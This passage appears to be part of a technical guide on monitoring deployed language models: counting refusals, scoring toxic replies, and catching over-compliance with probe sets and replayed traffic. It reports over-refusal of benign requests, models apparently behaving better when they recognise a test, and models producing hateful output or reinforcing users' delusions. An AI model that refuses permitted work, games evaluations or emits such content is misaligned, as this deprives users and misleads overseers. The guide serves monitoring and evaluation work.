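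OpenAI's equivalent is the finish reason "content_filter", which means that its filters have removed content. Its messages also have a field named "refusal", which OpenAI's *Class ChatCompletionContentPartRefusal* describes as holding a refusal message written by the model. Counting uses of this field would miss some prose refusals, because it can be empty when the model refuses. In the forum thread *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a developer posted a reply from the older GPT-4o mini that read "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", with an empty refusal field and the finish reason "stop". According to the thread, the field is for cases such as structured output, where the model has to fill in a fixed format and has no room for an ordinary sentence.

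Google marks blocked prompts and blocked replies separately. A blocked prompt comes back with a block reason, and Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* lists the values SAFETY, BLOCKLIST, PROHIBITED_CONTENT and OTHER. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* notes under OTHER that Gemini does not support every language, so a rise in OTHER blocks may be unrelated to safety.

| Provider | When a filter intervenes | When the model declines in prose |
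|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stop reason "refusal", with a category | Ordinary text, normally "end_turn" |
| OpenAI | Finish reason "content_filter" | Ordinary text, "stop" |
| Google | Block reason for a prompt, special finish reason for a reply | Ordinary text, "STOP" |

Google's entry in the last column comes from Google Cloud's image generation guide, which says that when a model refuses to generate an unsafe image, it usually does so in text.

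These markers can miss most refusals. Across the 16 models that Li and colleagues tested, filters blocked 2% of the harmful prompts and the models declined 77% in their own words, so counting only filter blocks would have found about one refusal in 40. Ordinary traffic will have a different split, which an operator can find only by running a text detector alongside the markers. The operator should keep the two counts separate, because a filter fault and a change in the model need different fixes.

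### Replies that are hard to label

If a user asks how to open a neighbour's locked door and the assistant explains how to find a locksmith, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* would count the reply as a refusal because it offers a safe alternative. *HealMed* would not, because it counted a refusal only when the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information. In Li and colleagues' data, 39% of the replies that did not comply provided some other useful content. Two operators could therefore report quite different refusal rates for the same model, and one operator could create a false jump in its rate by rewriting the judge's instructions.

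Annotators disagree most about partial answers. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators sorted replies into compliance, partial refusal and refusal. They agreed on 97% of the refusals but only 49% of the partial refusals. Under the definition used here, declining part of a request is a refusal, but labelling partial refusals separately lets the operator see whether a rise in refusals comes from the category labelled least consistently.

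Some models deflect, filling a reply with remarks such as "it's important to note that..." without answering. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts this as a refusal because the user gets nothing to act on. It also counts a reply as a refusal if it gives a harmless version of a harmful answer, with the usable details removed. It labels a question such as "Please provide the text you would like me to classify" as "ambiguous" because the model has neither declined nor answered.

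"I cannot" may also mean that the model is unable to do something. Only about 1% of the refusals in Li and colleagues' study gave inability as the reason, but their prompts were all harmful. Customers of an ordinary service also ask about orders, files and accounts. If the order database goes down, "I cannot see your order" might appear in hundreds of replies. Staff would want to know about that, but an alert that sent them to check the safety filters would waste their time.

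Empty replies have at least two causes. When a Claude classifier stops a request before any output is produced, the reply is empty and has the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes empty replies with the stop reason "end_turn", which typically occur when Claude treats its turn as complete after a tool has returned a result. A program that counts every empty reply as a refusal would also count this second kind.

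A program that checks only the stop reason can miss a refusal when fallback is used, meaning that a second Claude model answers a request the first declined. The reply then normally ends with "end_turn". Anthropic marks the switch with a "fallback" block in the reply and lists each attempt in the usage record. For about an hour afterwards, its servers may send later requests in the conversation straight to the second model. Those replies have no fallback block, because no model declined a request, but the model field and usage record still show which model ran.

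If the second model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal to the user. A surge in traffic could therefore increase the number of visible refusals even if the classifiers flag the same share of requests as before.

| Reply | How an operator could record it |
|---|---|
| Declines part of the request | Refusal, with the label "partial" |
| Offers a safe alternative instead of what the user asked for | Refusal, with the label "alternative given" |
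| Deflects without answering | Refusal |
| States that it lacks a tool, file or ability | Inability, in a separate count |
| Asks for missing information | Clarification, outside the refusal count |
| Contains no text | According to the stop reason |
| Comes from a fallback model | Refusal by the first model, answer for the user |

### Replies, conversations or users

The refusal rate also depends on what the operator counts. Suppose that on Monday 100 users each have one conversation and send five requests, and the model refuses one request from each of ten users. On Tuesday the users do the same, but the app now automatically resends each refused request twice. The model refuses every time, which is realistic because Anthropic says that resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal.

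| Unit | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10 of 500 (2%) | 30 of 520 (5.8%) |
| Requests that users typed | 10 of 500 (2%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Conversations with a refusal | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

The rate per reply nearly triples, although the model treats every request as it did on Monday. People can produce the same effect by pressing "try again". An app can also do so by leaving a flagged message in the conversation, because Claude's classifiers will keep refusing until the app removes or rewords that message.

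A rate per conversation avoids this problem but depends on how long people talk. If each reply has an independent chance r of being a refusal, a conversation of n replies contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With a per-reply refusal rate r of 2%, the share of conversations containing at least one refusal is 9.6% for five replies and 18.3% for ten. A redesign that encouraged longer conversations could therefore almost double this share. Real refusals tend to cluster, since one sensitive topic can lead to several, so the true increase would probably be smaller.

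Counting the users who receive refusals helps distinguish an attack from a fault. One person who sends 60 harmful requests in an hour would more than double the example service's refusals but add only one user to the count. A broken filter that causes the same number of refusals would probably affect dozens of people.

The denominator can also change the rate. Suppose an input filter makes 10 of the example service's 40 hourly refusals. Those requests never reach the model, so its log contains 30 refusals in 1,990 replies (1.5%), while users see 40 in 2,000 (2%). If the operator shifted more checking from the model to the filter, the rate in the model's log would fall, but users would notice no change. A dashboard should therefore show the numerator and denominator alongside the rate.

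### What Anthropic's published flag rates count

Anthropic has published two figures from real traffic that are easy to mistake for refusal rates. Both concern its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on artificial examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The forbidden content was mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Claude's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers running, measured on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 extra conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The figure excludes refusals that Claude would have made without the classifiers.

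The later figure is 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports it from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored live traffic but blocked nothing. It counts the queries that the system would have refused and excludes refusals in Claude's own words. At the same rate, the example service would have one flag an hour alongside its 40 refusals.

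Even within this system, the measured refusal rate depends on the stage at which the operator counts. A first stage that used little compute screened all traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to a more accurate second stage. An operator who counted first-stage flags would record a rate over 100 times higher than the share of traffic that the system would finally refuse.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the two figures and describes an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. The comparison is weak because one figure is an increase in refusals across conversations and the other is the share of queries refused. Both samples came from general traffic, so some of the flagged requests may have been harmful. Cunningham and colleagues report that their version of the earlier design refused 0.073% of production queries. The newer system's rate is about a third lower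 on that measure.

### Separating over-refusal from justified refusal

A detector that reads only the reply cannot identify an over-refusal, because "I can't help with that" is right for some requests and wrong for others. Someone has to compare the request with the service's policy, ideally without seeing the reply, so that the model's decision does not influence theirs. In the example service, 22 of the 40 refusals an hour are over-refusals, so staff who judged 100 randomly chosen refusals should find about 55. Their estimate of the over-refusal share would usually be within ten percentage points of the truth.

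Reviewers need to see everything the filter checked. Anthropic says the checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also cover files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. A reviewer who read only the user's message might record an over-refusal when the cause was a dangerous passage in an attached document.

Benchmarks don't require this work, because their makers have already judged the requests harmless. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 5,914 benign prompts from public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models refused so few prompts from the classic over-refusal suites that these tests now barely distinguish one model from another. Jordan logged classifier blocks separately from refusals, so a low refusal rate on these suites does not rule out a filter that blocks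 harmless prompts.

Specialised subjects give very different results. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of benign biology requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. These rates come from only 12 prompts, each sent five times, so another dozen could give different numbers. Framing also had a large effect. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of all the benchmark's prompts under the standard framing and 86.7% under one of the alternatives. A deployer should therefore test harmless requests from its own users, with its own system prompt.

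Total refusal rates can hide these differences. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half benign. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 47.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 44.5%, but Sonnet 5 refused 37 of the 100 benign sequences and Opus 4.8 only 18. Even refusing the toxin stand-ins is debatable, since the task was to detect danger. Switching from Sonnet 5 to Opus 4.8 would barely change the total refusal rate that an alert tracks, but researchers with harmless sequences would get about half as many refusals.

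## How is toxic output measured in live traffic?

Toxic replies are much rarer than refusals and, unlike many refusals, are ordinary text with no marker from the provider. To count them, an operator has to score the text with a detector, and the result depends heavily on the choice of detector and where it runs in the request's path.

### From text to a count

A toxicity detector scores a text in several categories. OpenAI's free moderation model, omni-moderation, returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no label for each of 13 categories, plus an overall "flagged" label. It classifies abuse aimed at a religion as "hate" and the same abuse aimed at chess players as "harassment".

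Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe how a small classifier arrives at such scores. The program puts the names of the categories in front of the text and processes everything together. It then computes a raw score s for each category and converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

GLiGuard converts its raw score for each harm category to a value between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88. GLiGuard assigns every category that reaches 0.5, so it can label one text as both hateful and violent. Meta's Llama Guard writes out its verdict as text, as a chatbot would, which takes longer.

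The operator chooses categories and a threshold to turn scores into a count. Suppose the example service counts replies that score at least 0.8 for hate or harassment. A reply that scores 0.93 for hate and 0.85 for harassment counts once. A war story that scores 0.9 for violence is not counted, because the policy defines toxic output as abuse.

A detector can rank texts well and still give a poor count of the toxic ones. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services in 2024. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements in which the hate is mostly implicit, Google's Perspective API ranked a hateful statement above a harmless one about 83% of the time. At the study's threshold, however, it missed 75% of the hateful statements and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful statements but also flagged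 more harmless ones.

OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that rules based on its scores may need to be recalibrated. An upgrade could therefore look like a burst of toxic output unless the operator marks it on the chart along with other changes.

### Classifiers, safety models and judges

Besides a dedicated classifier, an operator can use a safety model, which is a language model trained to label harmful text, or a general model as a judge. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems. Five of them show the range:

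| System | Hateful prompts found | Other harmful replies found | Harmless replies flagged | Seconds per reply | Cost per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation (classifier) | 76% | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.32 | Free |
| Llama Guard 4 (safety model) | 42% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 | $0.10 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (safety model) | 85% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 64% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.95 |
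| Ministral 3B (small general model) | 91% | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.01 |

Qwen3Guard classified harmful replies about as well as GPT-5.2 at roughly a tenth of the cost. Ministral is even cheaper, but it would wrongly flag about 138 of the example service's 2,000 replies an hour, when on average only 0.2 of them are toxic.

The benchmark does not measure how well any system finds hateful replies. Waibl and colleagues left hate speech out of the reply test because models tended to agree with hateful statements without adding anything new. The first column therefore covers only prompts. It includes just 100 of them, so a gap of a few points means little. None of the tests used live traffic.

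A judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions. Waibl and colleagues gave every general model the same short request to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for benign. In a separate trial, longer instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by ten points and lowered GPT-5.2's by four to eight.

Other comparisons from 2026 also suggest that model size matters less than one might expect. In *AdaGuard* (2026), Gemma 4 26B, a general model, had an F1 score of 90.3, the same as a trained safety model with 4 billion parameters that needs far less memory. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that a small classifier took 0.019 seconds per request and WildGuard took 0.744, though larger models still did better on replies and multilingual text. Scores can depend more on the test than on the model. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Llama Guard 4 scored 74 on OpenAI's moderation test set but only 51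 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts.

Perspective API was for years a standard tool for measuring toxicity, and in 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day. It is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, stopped taking new usage requests in February. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will end after 31 December and that Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Anyone who still relies on Perspective should score the same replies with both Perspective and its replacement before the service closes, because the old baseline will not carry over.

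### When abusive words are not abuse

Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline cases, which makes detectors look better than they are. The smallest Qwen3Guard model, on its strict setting, flagged 0.7% of their harmless prompts. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran the same model on harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as one that quotes a racist remark to condemn it. With the same labels counted as harmful, the model flagged 78–85% of these sentences in ten of the eleven languages tested.

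Many of these errors come from confusing the use of abusive words with the mention of them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) cites the example of someone who reports having deleted a comment that called a group dumb. Language models have many legitimate reasons to write abusive words:

- **Quotation:** a history student asks what a propaganda poster said.
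- **Fiction:** a novelist needs a villain who threatens people. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which GPT models wrote 3,309 synopses of popular American TV shows and OpenAI's filter flagged a substantial portion.
- **Translation:** a tenant asks for an English version of a threatening letter from a landlord, and an accurate translation is also threatening.
- **Content moderation:** a forum's staff ask why a comment broke the rules, and the answer repeats the slur.

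A harder case is when a user pastes in an insult about a colleague and asks the model to correct the spelling. The user wrote the abuse, but the model produced a correctly spelled version that the user may send. The service has to state in its policy whether this counts as toxic output.

OpenAI warns that a refusal may trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so a wave of abusive requests could look like a burst of toxic output even if the model refuses every one. GLiGuard avoids this with a rule that any reply it recognises as a refusal counts as safe.

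Scoring the request and the reply separately helps show where toxic text came from, and OpenAI can return both sets of scores along with the model's answer. If only the reply scores high, the abuse may have come from the model, as when Grok made Nazi references unprompted. These cases deserve their own count, although fiction will add false positives, since a polite request for a story can produce a villain's speech. If both score high, the model may be translating or quoting. An operator still shouldn't discard these cases, because many of Grok's July 2025 posts repeated toxic language from users' requests.

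### Dialects and languages

Some detectors rate text as more abusive because of its dialect. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which models labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as standard American English, and an "identity hate" score 8.8 times as high. A chatbot that writes formal English will seldom trigger this error, but one that mirrors its users' style might.

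In other languages, the larger problem can be missed abuse. Sabadin and colleagues tested detectors on implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults, and on harmless sentences that resemble hate. Two of the five systems they tested show how much the errors vary:

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
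|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Native speakers separated the hateful Arabic and Hindi sentences from the harmless ones quite accurately, so the sentences were not simply ambiguous. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard ranked English sentences clearly better than the smallest version did, but its results in Arabic and romanised Hindi were barely different. These models were built to judge requests to chatbots rather than hate speech, which may make them look worse here. Two of the paper's three authors work for a company that sells safety detection.

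If a fault produced ten implicitly hateful replies in English and ten in Arabic, Qwen3Guard 8B would flag about nine of the English replies and four of the Arabic ones. Operators therefore need a separate baseline for each language, and a flat Arabic count does not prove that nothing has happened. Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* similarly states that a "false" toxicity label means only that the model detected no toxicity.

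### Generated, blocked and delivered

The model *generates* a toxic reply, the output filter may *block* it, and any toxic reply that gets past the filter is *delivered* to a user. Suppose the example service has an output filter that normally catches four toxic replies in five:

| Day | Generated | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| A bad prompt makes the model ten times as toxic | 50 | 40 | 10 |
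| The operator installs a better filter | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Someone switches the filter off by mistake | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An operator who tracks only blocked replies will see the count rise slightly when the filter improves and drop to zero when the filter fails, even though users then receive five times as much abuse.

Amazon Bedrock's InvocationsIntervened counter has this weakness and also covers much more than toxicity. AWS lets customers split it by input and output and by type of policy, including forbidden topics, listed words and sensitive information. Without the split, a rise could come from employees typing credit card numbers. Even the count for the content policy alone combines hate and insults with sexual content and violence.

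The counter can rise even when the model has written nothing toxic. If trolls send the example service 300 abusive messages in an hour and its guardrail stops them all, the counter jumps because the filter is working. AWS recommends the counter for catching jailbreak attempts (efforts to get round a model's safeguards), so it is partly a measure of what users do. Dividing it by the total number of guardrail requests at least removes the effect of busier hours.

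To find out whether toxic replies are reaching users, the operator also has to score the replies that were delivered. This requires a second detector or human readers, because the filter would pass those replies again at the same threshold. If the number of blocked replies triples while toxicity in delivered replies stays flat, the filter is probably catching the additional toxic output.

A filter can flag a reply without blocking it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, intended for testing, in which the guardrail reports what it finds but takes no action. The severity chart on Microsoft's Azure dashboard includes flagged text that the filter let through, so a deployer can notice a rise in milder abuse.

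Streaming shows a reply while the model is still writing it, so users may see text that is later blocked. By default, Bedrock holds back each piece of text until it has checked it, as AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains. In asynchronous mode, users can read text before the check finishes. OpenAI's moderation scores for a streamed reply arrive only after the whole text is ready. If an app streams the text and deletes it afterwards, the operator should count the reply as delivered.

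### Why the average score hides a burst

A dashboard that shows the average toxicity score can miss a serious incident. Suppose the example service's 2,000 hourly replies normally average 0.02. If 20 of them become abusive and score 0.95, the average rises to only about 0.029. If 200 users instead ask for crime stories that score 0.12, the average rises to 0.03, even though nobody has received abuse.

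A change in the mix of languages can also change the average score, just as it can change a refusal rate. One classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested typically scored harmless text that resembles hate speech at 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese.

The number of replies above a fixed severity level is a better signal. In the hour with 20 abusive replies, the count above 0.8 would rise by 20, while the crime stories would add nothing. High percentiles also help if the operator picks the right one. The 99th percentile is the score that the top 1% of replies exceed, which is 20 replies an hour here. A burst of 20 would begin to move it, but a burst of two would barely change it. A plain count is easier to interpret when toxic output is as rare as it is on this service.

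As with refusals, counting the distinct users affected helps distinguish a fault in the service from one person provoking the model. An alarm on that person's conversation could catch the second case.

Near-identical replies are another useful clue, because a faulty prompt can put the same phrase into many conversations. Software can find them by splitting each reply into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and grouping replies that share most of their sequences. A group that suddenly reaches dozens of users deserves attention even if each reply has a toxicity score of only 0.5.

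### How much can a sample miss?

Operators of large services may score only a random sample of replies to save money. If they score a share f, and k toxic replies occur, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Sampling 5% of replies gives a 95% chance of missing any single toxic one. Fourteen toxic replies must occur before the sample is more likely than not to include one. The table gives the waiting times for the example service at its normal rate of 0.2 toxic replies an hour and at two an hour, the rate during the Grok-like fault imagined earlier.

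| Chance that the sample includes a toxic reply | Toxic replies needed | Time at the normal rate | Time during the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 70 hours | 7 hours |
| 90% | 45 | 9 days | 23 hours |
| 95% | 59 | 12 days | 30 hours |

If the fault lasted 16 hours, it would produce 32 toxic replies. The sample would have an 81% chance of including at least one of them, but would include fewer than two on average. One toxic reply in the sample is also weak evidence of a fault, since one would appear there about every four days at the normal rate.

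These figures assume that the detector flags every toxic reply it scores. If it flags only 80% of them, the effective sampling rate falls from 5% to 4%, and it takes 17 toxic replies to give the operator a 50% chance of detecting at least one, and 74 to give a 95% chance.

Estimates from a small sample are also rough. If a 5% sample contains three toxic replies, the estimate for all traffic is about 60, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 175. An operator who samples some segments more heavily than others, for example to get enough Arabic replies, has to weight the results before adding them up.

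The example service has little reason to score only a sample of its replies. At Waibl and colleagues' prices, scoring all 48,000 daily replies would cost about $4 with Qwen3Guard 8B and $46 with GPT-5.2, though long replies would cost more. A service with 100 million replies a day would pay about $95,000 a day for GPT-5.2, but only about $1,100 for Qwen3Guard with batch processing. In the two-stage arrangement suggested for refusals, the expensive judge would get the replies that the cheaper model scored high and a small random sample of the rest. Only the random sample would let the judge find abuse that the cheaper model scored low.

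## How can a model that complies too readily be noticed?

A detector can usually recognise abusive language from the reply alone. A reply that should have been a refusal is harder to find because it looks like any other helpful reply. If the model writes an email that tricks pensioners into giving away their bank details, the email is polite and well spelled, the log records a normal ending, and the user who asked for it has no reason to complain.

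Suppose the example service starts to answer 50% of its harmful requests instead of the usual 10%. It receives 20 of these an hour, so it now refuses 10 rather than 18. With the usual 22 refusals of harmless requests, total refusals fall from 40 to 32. The count falls to 32 or lower by chance in about one normal hour in nine, so an alert designed to avoid frequent false alarms would not fire.

Counting refusals over a whole day helps only partly. The daily total would fall from about 960 to 768, far more than chance would explain, but fewer over-refusals or fewer harmful requests could cause the same fall.

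### Counting answers to harmful requests

The operator needs a different rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. In the example, this share rises from 2 in 20 to 10 in 20, which stands out within the hour. If the labels were perfect and the true rate were 10%, an hourly count of ten or more answers in 20 would occur by chance about once in 16 years.

Calculating this rate requires two labels, one on the request and one on the reply. The request label should come from a second detector or a human reader, not from the filter that protects the service. If that filter stops recognising some kind of harmful request, the requests it misses will drop out of the count along with their answers, and the measured rate will look normal.

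Harmful requests are also rare, so a random sample of 1,000 conversations from the example service would contain only about ten. OpenAI describes a method called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. An operator who selects conversations this way has to correct for the selection before estimating a rate.

Replies also need careful labeling, because a model can respond safely without refusing, for example by explaining how a fraud works so that people can avoid it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests, measures the share of replies that OpenAI's policies allow, whether or not the model refused.

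Comparisons between models show that the refusal rate is a poor substitute for the rate of unsafe replies. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four models on Chinese safety questions. Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5 refused much more often than DeepSeek-V3.2 and gave far fewer unsafe replies, but the refusal rate did not explain the full ranking, and MiniMax still replied unsafely in 12.91% of cases. Over-refusal can also change without a similar change in harmful compliance. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, over-refusal rose from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused less than their predecessors, so a fall in refusals after a change of model may be the new model's normal level.

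### Building a probe set

An operator can also send the model its own set of harmful requests, called a probe set. It already knows which requests the model should decline, so it only needs to label the replies.

The prompts should come from the service's policy and cover every language the service supports. A bank might include requests for help with forged statements, and a pharmacy might include requests for prescription drugs without a prescription. The set also needs allowed requests that resemble the forbidden ones. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Prompts near the boundary between allowed and forbidden can give an earlier warning than prompts the model always refuses, which will reveal only a serious failure.

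Probes should go through the same system prompt and filters as customers' requests, because the route can affect the results. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o through both the ChatGPT app and the API, using another model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, while in the app it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. If the operator also sends the probes straight to the model, it can more easily tell whether a change comes from the model or from another part of the system.

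The number of prompts determines how small a change the operator can see. Suppose the model normally refuses 95% of 200 harmful prompts, or 190. If each refusal were an independent event with a 95% chance, the count would have a standard deviation, a measure of its usual spread, of

√(200 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 3.1

| Refusals out of 200 | Refusal rate | How often chance alone gives a result this low |
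|---|---|---|
| 186 | 93% | 1 run in 8 |
| 184 | 92% | 1 run in 23 |
| 182 | 91% | 1 run in 83 |
| 180 | 90% | 1 run in 375 |
| 170 | 85% | Less than 1 run in a million |

If the operator runs the set daily, chance alone will produce 184 or fewer refusals more than once a month, and 180 or fewer about once a year. A drop of ten refusals, or five percentage points, is therefore roughly the smallest that stands out in a single run. If the true refusal rate fell to 90%, results would scatter around 180, so nearly half of the runs would not show the drop clearly. A fall to 85% would be detectable in about 98% of runs.

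Refusal counts on real probe sets often vary less than the formula implies. If the model always refuses 180 of the prompts and refuses the other 20 half the time, the average is still 190 but the standard deviation is only 2.2. An operator can measure the standard deviation by running the set several times on an unchanged model.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the term "null test" for a comparison in which the true difference is zero. The smallest change that Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect was 11 to 23 percentage points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A better judging model would barely help, because the judge caused only 2–16% of the variation and the tested models' own randomness caused most of the rest. Rewording the same question also adds less information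 than it seems to, and Kaplan's statistics treat six wordings of one question as a single unit.

A steady total can hide changes in individual replies. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two versions of a system choose different outcomes:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request and gₜ(x) is what version t does with it, such as answer, decline or pass it to a person. Suppose an update makes the model answer ten probes that it used to refuse, and refuse ten that it used to answer. The refusal rate stays at 95%, but D, the share of probes the two versions handle differently, is 10%, and staff have 20 replies to read. Randomness keeps D above zero even when nothing has changed, so D needs a baseline too. D also misses cases where both versions answer but the new answer is more dangerous.

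Running all 200 prompts every hour would add 4,800 requests a day, equal to a tenth of the example service's traffic. The operator could instead run 20 prompts an hour and the full set once a day. If the model began answering half of all harmful requests, it would answer about ten of the 20 instead of one, which is enough to notice. The operator should tag the probes and exclude them from the live counts, because 190 extra refusals in an hour would set off the ordinary refusal alert. A deployer that rents its model should also warn the provider, which might otherwise mistake the probes for misuse.

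The full set should run after every known change, even one that looks harmless. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples, can weaken refusals as a side effect. In an exploratory comparison, Kaplan fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct medical advice, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points.

### What a probe set can miss

Probe sets become outdated as users make new kinds of requests and models learn to handle the old ones. OpenAI stopped relying on an earlier group of tests because recent models passed nearly all of them. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a permanent set of prompts, to keep results comparable over time, and on a new set, which can reveal problems that the permanent set no longer covers.

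Probes can also leak into training. If a model has learned the right responses to particular probes, its score may stay high while its behaviour on similar requests gets worse. To check for this, OpenAI drew half of the prompts in GPT-6 Astra's fixed tests of adversarial requests from a source it had not used for training data. A deployer cannot keep its probes secret from the provider, but it can replace a tenth of them each month and compare the model's results on the new and old probes.

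Newer models may recognise a probe as a test and behave better than usual, which OpenAI lists among the limits of traditional evaluations. Two judging models rated Kaplan's probes about 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. However, responses to the most test-like questions shifted no less than responses to the others, so recognition did not seem to have hidden the changes.

A model's reasoning setting can hide a change in its behavior. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, they were indistinguishable on questions about seeking resources or power beyond what a task needs. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on harmful advice gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. Replies to harmful requests followed the same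 pattern. An operator that shortens or disables reasoning to save money at busy times should run its probes under each setting that customers get.

Replaying real conversations avoids some of these problems. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took de-identified conversations from an older model's traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of turns would break the harassment policy without other safeguards, but warns that such estimates sometimes have significant biases. On a fixed set of deliberately difficult prompts, the same model broke that policy 17.8% of the time, or about 300 times as often. A probe set can therefore show that behaviour has changed, but it is a poor guide to how often users encounter the problem.

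GPT-5.5 also appeared to get worse on hateful content in the fixed set, scoring 0.868 compared with its predecessor's 0.943. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. The apparent failure came from the prompts and labels, so someone should read the changed replies before concluding that the model has become worse.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested the replay method on categories of bad behaviour whose live rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Replay estimated the new rate better than the previous model's live rate did in eight of 11 cases, and better than difficult prompts did in all four comparisons. Models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in replay as in real use. Outsiders have no live traffic to replay, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and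 Carroll, 2026) considers public conversations as a substitute.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A deployer can run its probes after every change only if it knows when changes happen. In an early study of how much updates matter, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent 100 sensitive questions, which the models were not supposed to answer directly, to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. The rise for GPT-3.5 is only six answers, so it could be chance. GPT-4's response rate on opinion-poll questions also fell, from 97.6% to 22.1%. The versions had separate dated names, so the study shows how much an update can change a model's behaviour, but it did not detect an unannounced update.

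Kirgis and colleagues found a larger reversal under a single model name. In August 2025 the API model "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user. In early October, on the same 14 opening messages, helpful behaviour exceeded harmful behaviour by a similar factor. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, on 3 October, after work that it says cut undesirable replies in sensitive mental-health conversations by 65–80%. That update may explain the reversal, if the API name already pointed to the new version at the time of the October test.

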